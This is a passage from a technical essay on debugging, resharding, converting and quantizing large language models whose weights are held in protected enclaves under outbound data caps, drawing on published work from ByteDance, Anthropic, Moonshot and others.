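Sometimes a chip gets a calculation wrong even though the program and the data are fine. Meta (2025) calls this silent data corruption when the hardware leaves no detectable trace of the error. It is rare on any one chip but not in a large cluster. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

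Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The faults changed the gradients slightly, by at most 5.1 percent of their size. In training from scratch, the loss curves looked almost identical, but the weights diverged. Fine-tuning an existing model on some of the faulty machines also produced loss spikes. On one of them, a spike near the end of training left the model with zero accuracy on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent.

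The researchers found the faults by comparing whole tensors, but summarized the results as the share of wrong values and the size of the errors. When they compared two machines once per step, the gradients differed every time, but when they compared them after every block, the faulty machine hardly ever erred. They attributed this to the extra pauses, which reduced the load on the chips. Frequent checks may therefore suppress the fault an engineer is trying to find.

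The symptoms alone may not reveal a faulty chip. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports tests in which hardware faults caused short spikes in the loss, the gradient norm and the attention logits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in computing queries and keys had especially lasting effects. An engineer who saw only the largest attention logits could easily mistake such a fault for Moonshot's problem. Repeating the calculation on another chip would show whether the first chip was at fault.

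*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, started ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two attempts but not in the next two, then spiked again in later attempts at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline.

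ByteDance has since automated the search. Its system divides the cluster into two groups that process the same data and should get identical results. At the boundaries between stages of the model, it computes a hash of each tensor, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the tensor does. If the two groups' hashes differ, engineers remove the suspect machines and training resumes within an hour. Another job then replays the step where they differed, with hashes for every layer, and finds the faulty chip. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

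Ordinary stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's faulty chips, because many faults appear only with particular data. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a reliable test must use the exact model, checkpoint and data that triggered the failure. This is a strong reason to give the test program the real weights, but the engineers themselves only need to know which chip to replace.

### How much data has to leave

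*Kimi K2* describes a model with 61 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and vectors of 7,168 numbers. Recording one 4-byte maximum for each of the 3,904 heads produces about 16 KB of data a step. RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour would let through the maxima for about 25 steps each hour. The table compares this with more detailed measurements.

| What leaves the protected system | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
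|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit of every head, one step | 16 KB | 2.3 minutes |
| A histogram with 64 bars for every head, one step | 1 MB | 2.5 hours |
| One layer's input vectors for 4,096 tokens, at 16 bits | 59 MB | 6 days |
| One matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, at 16 bits | 103 MB | 10.7 days |

Even the smallest of these measurements, one maximum per head at each step, would total 3.6 GB over the whole run, slightly more than the cap allows in a year. Moonshot used 67 million tokens per step, so the run had about 231,000 steps. The program could instead send one maximum per layer, which is 244 bytes a step, and keep the full record inside. The cap would then allow about 1,600 steps an hour. When a layer looks suspicious, an engineer could request the values for its 64 heads over the last thousand steps, which would be 256 KB.

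Ten days is far too long to wait for a whole matrix during a training run, and an engineer who compares a matrix before and after a spike needs two versions of it. The comparison therefore has to run where the weights are.

### Fixed measurements and replays

A company could do most of this work with two kinds of signed program inside a weight enclave. One would send out a fixed stream of measurements, such as the loss, the gradient norm, the size of Adam's averages and the largest attention logit per layer. The other would run after an alarm. It would load a checkpoint, replay the steps before the spike, and report where the result differs from a run on other chips or with an older version of the software.

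ByteDance already debugs its training in much this way, for reasons unrelated to protecting weights. In a run on about a thousand chips, the gradient norm triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping parts of the software without finding the cause. It was a timing error in the program that computes gradients for the token vectors, which occasionally corrupted a few rows. At the first affected step, the loss changed by only about 0.00001.

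*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the tool that ByteDance now uses for such cases. The tool computes a small, fixed-size fingerprint of the tensors at set points in the model, such as the attention blocks. It then compares a faulty run's fingerprints with those of a reference run and reports the first point where they differ. It has helped diagnose 20 bugs in production, in minutes instead of days.

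The five lost days show that engineers can struggle to find a fault even with access to the weights. Zhou and colleagues mention no limits on what the developers could read, but full copies of all the tensors would have been too large to store, even without a security rule against copying them. The fingerprints solved both problems because they are small enough to store and to send out. They can identify the faulty operation but not what is wrong with it, and they don't help if the reference run contains the same error, as when an optimizer makes attention logits explode on every chip.

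Fixed telemetry also takes preparation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, note that FlashAttention normally doesn't output its largest attention logit. To get it, engineers have to modify the program or compute the scores again, and Huang and colleagues consider both unacceptable in a large run. Moonshot's program, however, recorded these maximum logits throughout training. A company that wants this number after a spike would have to set up the recording before training starts.

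### A failure that nobody has a tool for

Huang and colleagues also built a monitor for the rounding problem that Qiu and Yao had discovered. It periodically compares the query and key weights with those from 500 steps earlier and measures how strongly the changes concentrate in a few directions. To test it, they reduced the precision of the arithmetic in a model with 8 billion parameters. In the most severe case, the monitor showed a clear deviation by step 15,000, while the loss was still falling. The loss began to rise only at about step 19,000. The monitor is well suited to an enclave because it reads entire matrices but returns only a few numbers.

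But Huang and colleagues could design their monitor only because Qiu and Yao had already explained the failure. Huang's team expects every new type of module to need its own monitor. Someone therefore has to investigate each new kind of failure before a suitable tool exists.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard allows for this, since engineers can write a new probe and submit it for review and signature. But engineers need the result of one step to decide what to try next. Qiu and Yao went through at least a dozen rounds of changing the program or choosing something new to measure, and they could not have planned most of these at the start. If every round had needed a review, the reviews alone would have taken two full days at four hours each, or almost two weeks at a day each.

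The cost depends on what the cluster does in the meantime. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which its developers priced at $5.576 million, or $2 an hour per chip. At that rate, the 16,000 chips that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model cost $32,000 an hour. Leaving them idle for two days would cost about $1.5 million, and twelve days would cost $9.2 million, well over the price of DeepSeek-V3's training run. Newer chips cost more to rent, and the largest clusters are now bigger.

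These figures are an upper limit, because a cluster rarely has to sit idle. Engineers can roll back and continue the run while colleagues investigate, as ByteDance does with faulty chips, or use the machines for another job. Continuing makes less sense when the cause is in the weights or the optimizer state, as with a time-bomb spike, because the run may fail again and the company will have paid for training it has to throw away.

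Reviewers could also approve more flexible tools in advance. One signed program could let engineers rerun any layer at a higher precision, and another could compute standard statistics for any tensor they name. These two programs would have covered perhaps half of Qiu and Yao's steps. If a tool returns individual entries, its output would have to count toward the cap.

RAND's interface B, which accepts unreviewed code, would avoid the wait. Nearly everything in these diagnoses fits into a few hundred kilobytes once a program has summarized it. Qiu and Yao, however, needed pictures of whole tensors to notice that their matrices looked alike. Engineers could view such pictures in an isolated room, but the room would need a great deal of hardware. Moonshot spread each copy of Kimi K2 over 256 chips during training, so replaying even one step takes a sizable cluster. A company would probably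 have to connect the room's screens and keyboards to the training network.

Engineers can sometimes avoid using the protected weights by reproducing the failure in a small model that nobody needs to guard. Qiu and Yao worked on GPT-2, and Chen and colleagues induced loss spikes in models with as few as 28 million parameters. But some failures don't appear in small models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a family of chemistry models whose loss jumped during long runs and never recovered. This never happened in models with fewer than ten layers. The developers diagnosed the problem by analyzing the weight matrices.

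## Moving a checkpoint between layouts and chips

After a loss spike, engineers often restart training from an older checkpoint on fewer machines, because they have taken the faulty ones offline. The checkpoint's files are split for the original number of machines, so a program has to split the model again. Moving a checkpoint to other software or another type of chip requires similar work. The program reads every weight and writes out a complete model, but the engineers who run it seldom need to look at the weights themselves.

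### Why a checkpoint comes in pieces

Training software divides a large model among chips in several ways at once. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ByteDance's checkpoint system on a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, using 2,400 chips. Each group of four chips held ten layers, with every large matrix split among the four, so eight groups, or 32 chips, held one complete model. There were 75 of these 32-chip sets, and each trained its own copy of the model on different data.

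To save a checkpoint, all the machines write their own parts to shared storage at the same time, because merging the parts first would mean sending the whole model across the network. ByteDance used to need about 200 seconds to save a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 chips this way. Its newer system saves a 405-billion-parameter model from 8,960 chips in 51 seconds, but interrupts training for only 0.6 seconds.

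The pieces fit only the layout that produced them. Suppose four chips each save three rows of a 12-row matrix to a file, and the matrix is later loaded onto three chips, which need four rows each. The first chip needs all of the first file and one row of the second, and the next chip needs the other two rows of the second file and two rows of the third. Engineers call dividing the matrix again in this way resharding.

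Resharding is very common. Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance's platform needed it over six months, and how long it took on average when engineers ran it as a separate job:

| Reason | Times in six months | Average length of a separate job |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a training run | 1,870 | 31 minutes |
| Moving to the next training stage | 13,080 | 11 minutes |
| Evaluating the model | 19,844 | 10 minutes |

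That is about 190 a day. At these averages, running a separate job for each one would have taken around 6,600 hours, and the training or evaluation would have had to wait for those jobs.

### Resharding step by step

ByteDance replaced the separate jobs with a system that reshards a checkpoint while loading it. The system keeps an index that lists each piece's tensor name, its position and size within the full tensor, and its location in the files. Some pieces are not rectangular. For example, if two chips divide a matrix of three rows and two columns equally, each gets three numbers, or one and a half rows. The index lists the full row and the single number as separate blocks.

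Loading takes six steps:

1. The program for each chip opens the index.
2. It looks up which saved pieces overlap with the part of the model it needs, and writes a plan for reading them.
3. A coordinating program collects all the plans. Where several chips need the same piece, it divides the reading among them so that nobody reads anything twice.
4. The coordinator sends back the final plans.
5. Each program reads its share from storage, copies it to its chip and passes it on to other chips that need it.
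6. All the programs wait until the last one has finished, so that training can't start with a half-loaded model.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, moving the weights and optimizer state from 2,400 chips to 4,800 took 62 seconds, compared with 126 seconds using an existing tool for the Megatron software. Moving back to 2,400 chips took 54 seconds. The slowest part was restoring the program's place in the training data, including text it had read but not yet used. With this step included, the move to 4,800 chips took 401 seconds.

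*Universal Checkpointing* (2024) instead rewrites the checkpoint first, so that each named tensor is stored whole in its own set of files. Any layout can then load the parts it needs from these files. This simplifies the index, but the conversion creates another full copy of the model in storage.

Resharding is well suited to an audited job because the procedure hardly changes and the output goes to chips that were going to hold the model anyway. Wan and colleagues checked for errors by comparing the loss before and after resharding, which takes only a few numbers. Reviewers could not approve 190 runs a day by hand, so they would have to approve the program once and let engineers choose the settings.

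ByteDance's older scripts would have been much harder to review than their replacement. Engineers had to adapt them for every new situation, and each change would have needed a new signature. The replacement has about 20,000 lines, compared with 3,193 in the longest of the older scripts, but one review could cover every layout it supports. The old jobs also wrote a new checkpoint for each layout, and a company would have to guard every copy.

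The path setting is dangerous, though. ByteDance's program chooses the storage system based on the path the user types, and the options include a machine's local disk. A signed program that accepted any path could copy the model anywhere the machine can reach. The company would have to build a short list of permitted destinations into the program, or block all others on the network.

### Converting between formats

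Resharding changes only how the files divide the tensors. Format conversion also changes the tensors, because two programs can arrange the same model differently. NVIDIA's *Megatron Bridge Conversion Technical Details* describes how the company's software converts between the Megatron and Hugging Face formats one tensor at a time, so that no single chip has to hold the whole model in memory.

Often the program only has to rename a tensor. For example, "down_proj" in the second block of a Hugging Face layer is called "linear_fc2" in Megatron. Other tensors have to be merged or split, because Hugging Face stores the query, key and value weights of an attention block as three matrices and Megatron combines them into one. If the two formats use different number types, the program also converts every weight to the new type.

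Mixture-of-experts models need the most rearranging. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* describes a training framework that joins two matrices from every expert into a single tensor, so a layer with 128 experts goes from 256 matrices to one. The framework saves its checkpoints in the joined form, so a model can finish training in a different format from the one it started in. Hugging Face's library now does many such conversions during loading. Its *Dynamic weight loading* describes them as reversible operations, such as splitting and merging, that run in a set order.

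The worst conversion mistakes produce no error message. Megatron combines the attention weights into one matrix, grouped by head. With two heads, the first head's query, key and value weights come first, followed by the second head's. If a conversion script instead stores both queries, then both keys, then both values, the matrix has the same name and shape and loads normally, but the heads use the wrong weights. The same can happen if the script swaps two matrices of the same shape or fails to transpose a square one.

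Small differences between model versions also cause trouble. Alibaba's Qwen2 adds a constant to its queries, keys and values. Qwen3 instead normalizes its queries and keys, so NVIDIA's software needs separate instructions for Qwen3. Training settings can matter too. LoongForge's *Checkpoint Conversion for LLM* warns that when users convert the 8-bit weights of DeepSeek V3.1, a small constant in the converter has to match the one they use in training.

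Conversion suits an audited job for the same reasons resharding does. The signed program needs new instructions for each new architecture, but these are short. NVIDIA's instructions for Qwen3 are about a hundred lines long, mostly a list of names, which a reviewer can check without seeing any weights.

### Why two correct systems disagree

Engineers check a conversion with a parity test, in which they run the same text through the old and new systems and compare the logits or probabilities. The numbers may not match exactly even when the conversion is correct, because computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result.

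Two programs without bugs can get different sums from the same numbers by adding them in different orders. For example, they might add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16, whose numbers are 2 apart just above 256. If the first program starts with 256 + 1, the exact answer, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. Adding the remaining 1 gives 256 again. If the second program starts with 1 + 1, it gets 2, and then 258.

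Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example at higher precision. The AI company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

Such differences can arise because the order in which a chip adds numbers changes with the batch size, the number of inputs the chip processes together. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program divides each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. Many engineers blame the differences on cores finishing in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines found that this explains little when a finished model runs, because most programs add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times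 and got identical results.

Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The numbers in the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each was a sum of 4,096 products that could be as large as a million. A public service's batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so a customer can get different answers to the same prompt even if the program always picks the most probable token.

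Engineers can prevent this by writing programs that add in the same order at every batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that 1,000 identical runs of a model gave 80 different outputs. With the new programs, all 1,000 outputs matched, with about 34 percent overhead. These programs don't ensure the same results on different chips, however. Thinking Machines notes that results may still change with the hardware or software version.

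A parity test should compare the two systems on a fixed text rather than on text each generates itself, because once two answers diverge, their later logits are no longer comparable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all change a model's answers significantly. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

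### How close is close enough

Engineers need a tolerance that allows for rounding but still catches real errors. One common measure, k3, is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the ratio of one system's probability for a token to the other's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.005 when r is 1.1, and about 0.31 when r is 2. The test averages k3 over many tokens.

Those happen to be close to the values in a real case, which jianyuh describes in *MoE Numeric Parity* (2026). Researchers were setting up Qwen3.5-MoE, which accepts both text and images, on software from Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers. They found that k3 was 0.005 for text tokens and 0.296 for image tokens. The first 40 layers looked fine when the researchers tested them one by one, but tiny differences were building up. When they replaced only the mixture-of-experts blocks with the Hugging Face versions,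 k3 fell to 0.000 for both kinds of token.

Hugging Face's code rounded each expert's output to 16 bits before adding it, while Fireworks added the outputs at 32 bits. The Fireworks method was more precise but failed the parity test, which measures only whether the two versions agree. A model trained with one kind of rounding may well work best with that same rounding.

Zhou and colleagues think tolerances are generally unreliable. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but indicate a serious bug when it appears in a normalization constant. A looser tolerance causes fewer false alarms but hides more bugs. The researchers prefer to use the same random numbers, data order and calculation methods on both sides, and then require every bit to match. This works surprisingly often. ByteDance has matched runs from different training frameworks this way, and its teams also use the method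 to check work on different types of chip. Where exact agreement is impractical, engineers still need a tolerance, and can gauge the normal noise by running the old system twice with different batch sizes.

Either kind of test can return very little data. With GPT-3's vocabulary, the full logits for one token position take up about 200 KB at 32 bits each, so RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour would allow only two tokens an hour. But k3 needs only one probability per token from each system. At 4 bytes each, the same cap allows 100,000 tokens an hour, even if the two systems are at different sites and one has to send its probabilities to the other. A mediated tool can run this comparison on a fixed set of test texts.

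### Anthropic's three bugs

In the late summer of 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to resolve them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is Anthropic's unusually detailed account of what can go wrong when a company runs the same models on different chips. Anthropic used Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and it sold access through its own service and those of Amazon and Google. It had "strict equivalence standards" for all of them, as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

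| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; fix began on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Compiler fault in token selection | August 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

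The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this far more common. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

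The second fault was easier to recognize. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change that caused this on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits because they run faster that way, so steps sometimes disagreed about which token was most probable. Suppose the highest probability is 0.3025, which the 16-bit format BF16 rounds up to about 0.3027. If a later step keeps only tokens with at least the rounded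 probability but works at 32 bits, it compares the unrounded 0.3025 with 0.3027 and drops the best token.

Anthropic added a workaround, and in August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause. It then removed the workaround, and this exposed another fault, in the approximate method the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only for the least likely of those tokens, but the compiled version returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

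The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic found that the fault also depended on which calculations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers first saw it in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. They then found that user complaints about Opus 3 fit the same pattern. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

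A parity test on logits would have missed this third fault, because the logits were correct and the error came afterwards. It would also have missed the first if engineers had tested each server only with the requests meant for it. Companies therefore also have to compare the tokens chosen, on the servers that customers use. Anthropic has promised continuous tests of this kind. When users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could immediately rule out a fault in the systems that run the models.

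Several things slowed the investigation in 2025. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers also had only limited access to users' conversations. Anthropic wrote that its privacy and security controls kept them from examining the conversations they needed "to identify or reproduce bugs" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Much of the evidence came from users, and Anthropic thanked them for their detailed reports in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

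These limits applied to conversations, not weights. None of the faults was in the weights, and Anthropic did not mention restricted access to them as a problem. But the case shows that access controls can delay repairs. Anthropic's answer was to keep the controls and build better debugging tools, which is also the obvious approach for protecting weights.

### Debugging a conversion by hand

Fixed tools are not enough when a conversion fails the parity test for an unknown reason, but engineers can still do much of the debugging without the real weights. A converter rearranges numbers without regard to their values, so engineers can run it on a fake checkpoint in which each number encodes its original position. The output then shows whether the converter has swapped, transposed or wrongly interleaved anything.

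Faults that depend on the values are harder. Examples include rounding errors and a case Zhou and colleagues describe, in which a single wrong bit in the choice of experts later caused tensors of the wrong shape. Engineers need the real model to debug such faults, at least until they know what triggers them. They would probably compare layers and replace one part at a time, as the researchers did with Qwen3.5-MoE. Each attempt returns only a few numbers. Printing a thousand samples of 64 weights each would add 128 KB at 16 bits, about a third of what RAND's example cap allows in an hour.

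RAND's interface B would therefore support most of this work, but engineers would again have to wait for a review of every attempt under Thiergart and colleagues' draft. Even a reviewed probe might have hidden Anthropic's compiler fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were enabled.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem with a reproducer, a short piece of code that triggers a fault on its own. It sent one to the compiler's engineers, who did not work for Anthropic, and printed it in the postmortem. The code gave the right answer on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU, so the engineers could study the fault without access to Claude. If the fault had appeared only with the real weights, Anthropic would have had to let outsiders into its protected systems or do without their help.

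### Copies for other sites

Engineers can do all these tasks without taking the model out of its protected store, but moving it to another site or another company's cloud requires an approved copy. Such transfers are a normal part of the business. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) describes Anthropic as still relying on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs and getting its computing power from several providers.

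These copies are rare enough for people to approve each one, unlike the 190 reshardings a day at ByteDance. A company with three sites needs two transfers for each new model, whether over a network or, as in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, on encrypted drives. It can keep the number that low by sending every site the same files and running the signed conversion program at each site. Converting the model first would create a separate set of files for every type of chip, each another complete copy of the model to keep track of.

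## Quantizing a model, and the 2024 leak of a Mistral model

Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. Like a format converter, a quantization program reads every weight and writes out a complete model. But the new model takes about a quarter of the original's space and is usually a little less accurate.

Quantizing a model shrinks the memory its weights take up, so it needs fewer chips. It also generates text faster, because the chips have to read all the weights they use for each token. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) ran the largest version of OPT, with 175 billion parameters, on a single 80 GB chip by storing it at 3 bits per weight. At 16 bits, the model needed five of these chips and generated text less than a third as fast.

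### Scales, blocks and calibration

Post-training quantization starts with a model that has finished training. The program divides each weight by a number called the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value the format allows. It stores the rounded value, and the chip later multiplies it by the scale to get an approximate weight. The main 4-bit floating-point formats allow 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.27 becomes 2.7, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.3.

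Quantization programs divide each row of a weight matrix into blocks of, for example, 32 neighboring weights that share a scale. If the whole matrix shared one scale, a single large weight would make that scale large, and at 4 bits many of the small weights would round to zero.

Plain rounding needs only the weights. More accurate methods also need calibration, in which the program runs sample text through the model and records the inputs that reach each layer. An error in a weight matters more if that weight usually multiplies a large input. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from randomly chosen web pages, about 262,000 tokens in all. This amount is still common, and *QuantForge* (2026), which describes a system for finding better 4-bit methods, uses the same amount.

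### How GPTQ works

GPTQ, the method that Frantar and colleagues introduced, tries to preserve the output of each layer rather than the weights themselves. If W is a weight matrix, X the inputs from the calibration text and Ŵ the quantized matrix, GPTQ looks for the Ŵ that minimizes

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

which is the sum of the squared errors in the layer's outputs.

Suppose a layer multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight of 1.4 and adds the results, and the format allows only whole-number weights. The calibration text supplies two pairs of inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the correct outputs are 2.8 and 4.2. Plain rounding changes both weights to 1, so the outputs become 2 and 3. The squared errors total 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08.

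GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, which lowers it by 0.4, but then changes the second weight to compensate. If the second weight rises by d, the errors in the two outputs are d − 0.4 and d − 0.8. The sum of their squares is smallest when d is 0.6, so the second weight becomes exactly 2. The outputs are 3 and 4, and the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding, but the total squared error is 26 times smaller.

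The same idea works for rows with thousands of weights. GPTQ computes the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs vary together. When it rounds weight number q and so introduces an error e, the original value minus the rounded one, it adds

−e · (column q of H⁻¹) / (entry q,q of H⁻¹)

to the weights it has not yet rounded. H depends only on the inputs, so every row of the matrix can use the same one. This makes the method fast enough for very large models.

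The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. The program loads one part of the model, an attention block and the block that follows it, together with the inputs that the calibration text produces there.
2. It computes H for each matrix.
3. It rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns after each one.
4. It sends the inputs through the quantized part to get the inputs for the next part, so that later layers can compensate for earlier errors.

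Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize OPT in about four hours on one chip. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OPT had a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits and 8.37 after GPTQ reduced it to 4 bits. Plain rounding to 4 bits gave 10.54, which is worse than the 16-bit version of an OPT model less than a tenth the size. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model useless, with a perplexity of over 7,000, while GPTQ gave 8.68.

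### The 4-bit formats of 2025 and 2026

Newer chips can calculate directly with two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both use the set of values from 0 to 6 described above and give each block an 8-bit scale. MXFP4, an industry standard, has blocks of 32 numbers, and its scales must be powers of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has blocks of 16, and its scales can also take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also adds a scale for the entire tensor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) credits the smaller blocks and finer scales with making large values more accurate and rounding fewer small ones to zero.

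*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the coarse scales of MXFP4 cause errors. The usual rule rounds the largest number in a block down to a power of two and divides by 4 to get the scale. If the largest number is 0.9, the power of two is 0.5 and the scale is 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by 0.125 gives 7.2, but the format's largest value is 6, so the model uses 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 instead of 0.9. NVFP4 can store a scale close to 0.15, which puts 0.9 near 6.

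They propose doubling the scale whenever the largest number would come out at 7 or more. In this example, the scale becomes 0.25, so 0.9 turns into 3.6, rounds to 4 and comes back as 1.0. The error falls from 0.15 to 0.10, although the small numbers in the block become less precise. The new rule beat the usual one in 67 percent of the configurations they tested with 4-bit weights and activations.

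*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses in each of the two formats. The researchers reduced both the weights and the activations of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to 4 bits, then averaged its scores on four tests of knowledge, math and language. The table gives the share of the 16-bit score that remained.

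| Format | Plain rounding | GPTQ | GPTQ adapted to the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 87.8 percent | 89.5 percent | 93.3 percent |
| NVFP4 | 94.7 percent | 95.9 percent | 96.1 percent |

Formats with 8 bits kept more than 99 percent. Losses on some tests were larger than average. On grade-school math problems, the score fell from 85 to 68 with plain rounding to MXFP4, and to 76 with the adapted method.

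The adapted method first mixes the weights in each block so that a single large one no longer determines the scale. For example, it turns the pair (8, 0) into roughly (5.7, 5.7). It mixes the activations in the same way, so the outputs would not change if the arithmetic were exact. Mixing helped MXFP4 but made plain rounding to NVFP4 slightly worse, because NVFP4's small blocks already limit the error that one large number can cause.

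These results overstate the loss for a large model whose developer quantizes only the weights. Egiazarian and colleagues attribute about half the error to the activations, and they found that large models kept up to 98 or 99 percent of their scores in both formats. Methods have since improved. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that better scales reduced MXFP4's average disadvantage against NVFP4 from 10 percent to less than 1 percent. Frumkin and colleagues tested six models and found that the choice of method affected accuracy as much as the choice of format, and that the best method differed between models.

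### Models trained to be small

Some developers now use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during the last stages of training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models whose expert weights were trained this way in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. The larger model's expert blocks hold 114.7 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters. They take up 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the rest take up 4.2 GB at 16 bits. The total of about 65 GB matches the published file size and fits on one 80 GB chip, whereas a 16-bit version would need three. OpenAI compared the models mainly with its other models, such as o4-mini, and those comparisons can't measure how much accuracy was lost by using the 4-bit format.

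Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking this way because reasoning models write very long answers, and its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* warns that ordinary quantization often makes these models substantially worse. The company trained the experts for INT4, a format with 16 evenly spaced values, which roughly doubled the model's speed. It reported all its benchmark results for the 4-bit version. For Kimi K3, it used MXFP4 weights starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

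NVIDIA (2026) later converted Kimi K3 from MXFP4 to NVFP4 without any calibration text. Of six benchmark scores, three rose and three fell, all by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that switching between 4-bit formats has little effect on performance, but it doesn't show how K3 would perform at 16 bits.

Models can also remain useful below 4 bits. *GSQ* (2026) reports reducing most of the expert weights in Kimi K2.5 from 4 bits to 2. The model largely kept its performance in math and programming but did worse on difficult science questions. *GSQ* attributes this partly to the calibration text, which was mostly math and code. The gap was much smaller in a later test on Kimi K2.6 with more varied calibration text, though the change of model makes the comparison less certain.

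Quantization-aware training matters for security because a thief who takes the 4-bit files of a model trained this way gets the same model that customers use.

### The size of a compact copy

An MXFP4 block holds 32 numbers of 4 bits and one scale of 8 bits, which is 136 bits, or 17 bytes. A trillion parameters fill 31.25 billion blocks, so the model takes up about 531 GB. Kimi K2 Thinking's files are somewhat larger, at 594 GB according to Willison, because Moonshot quantized only the experts.

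For its fourth security level, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves each year to 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 100 GB for a 2 TB model. The table shows how much of each version could leave under this limit.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size at a trillion parameters | Share that fits into 100 GB | Years for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 2 TB | 5 percent | 20 |
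| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 563 GB | 18 percent | 5.6 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 531 GB | 19 percent | 5.3 |

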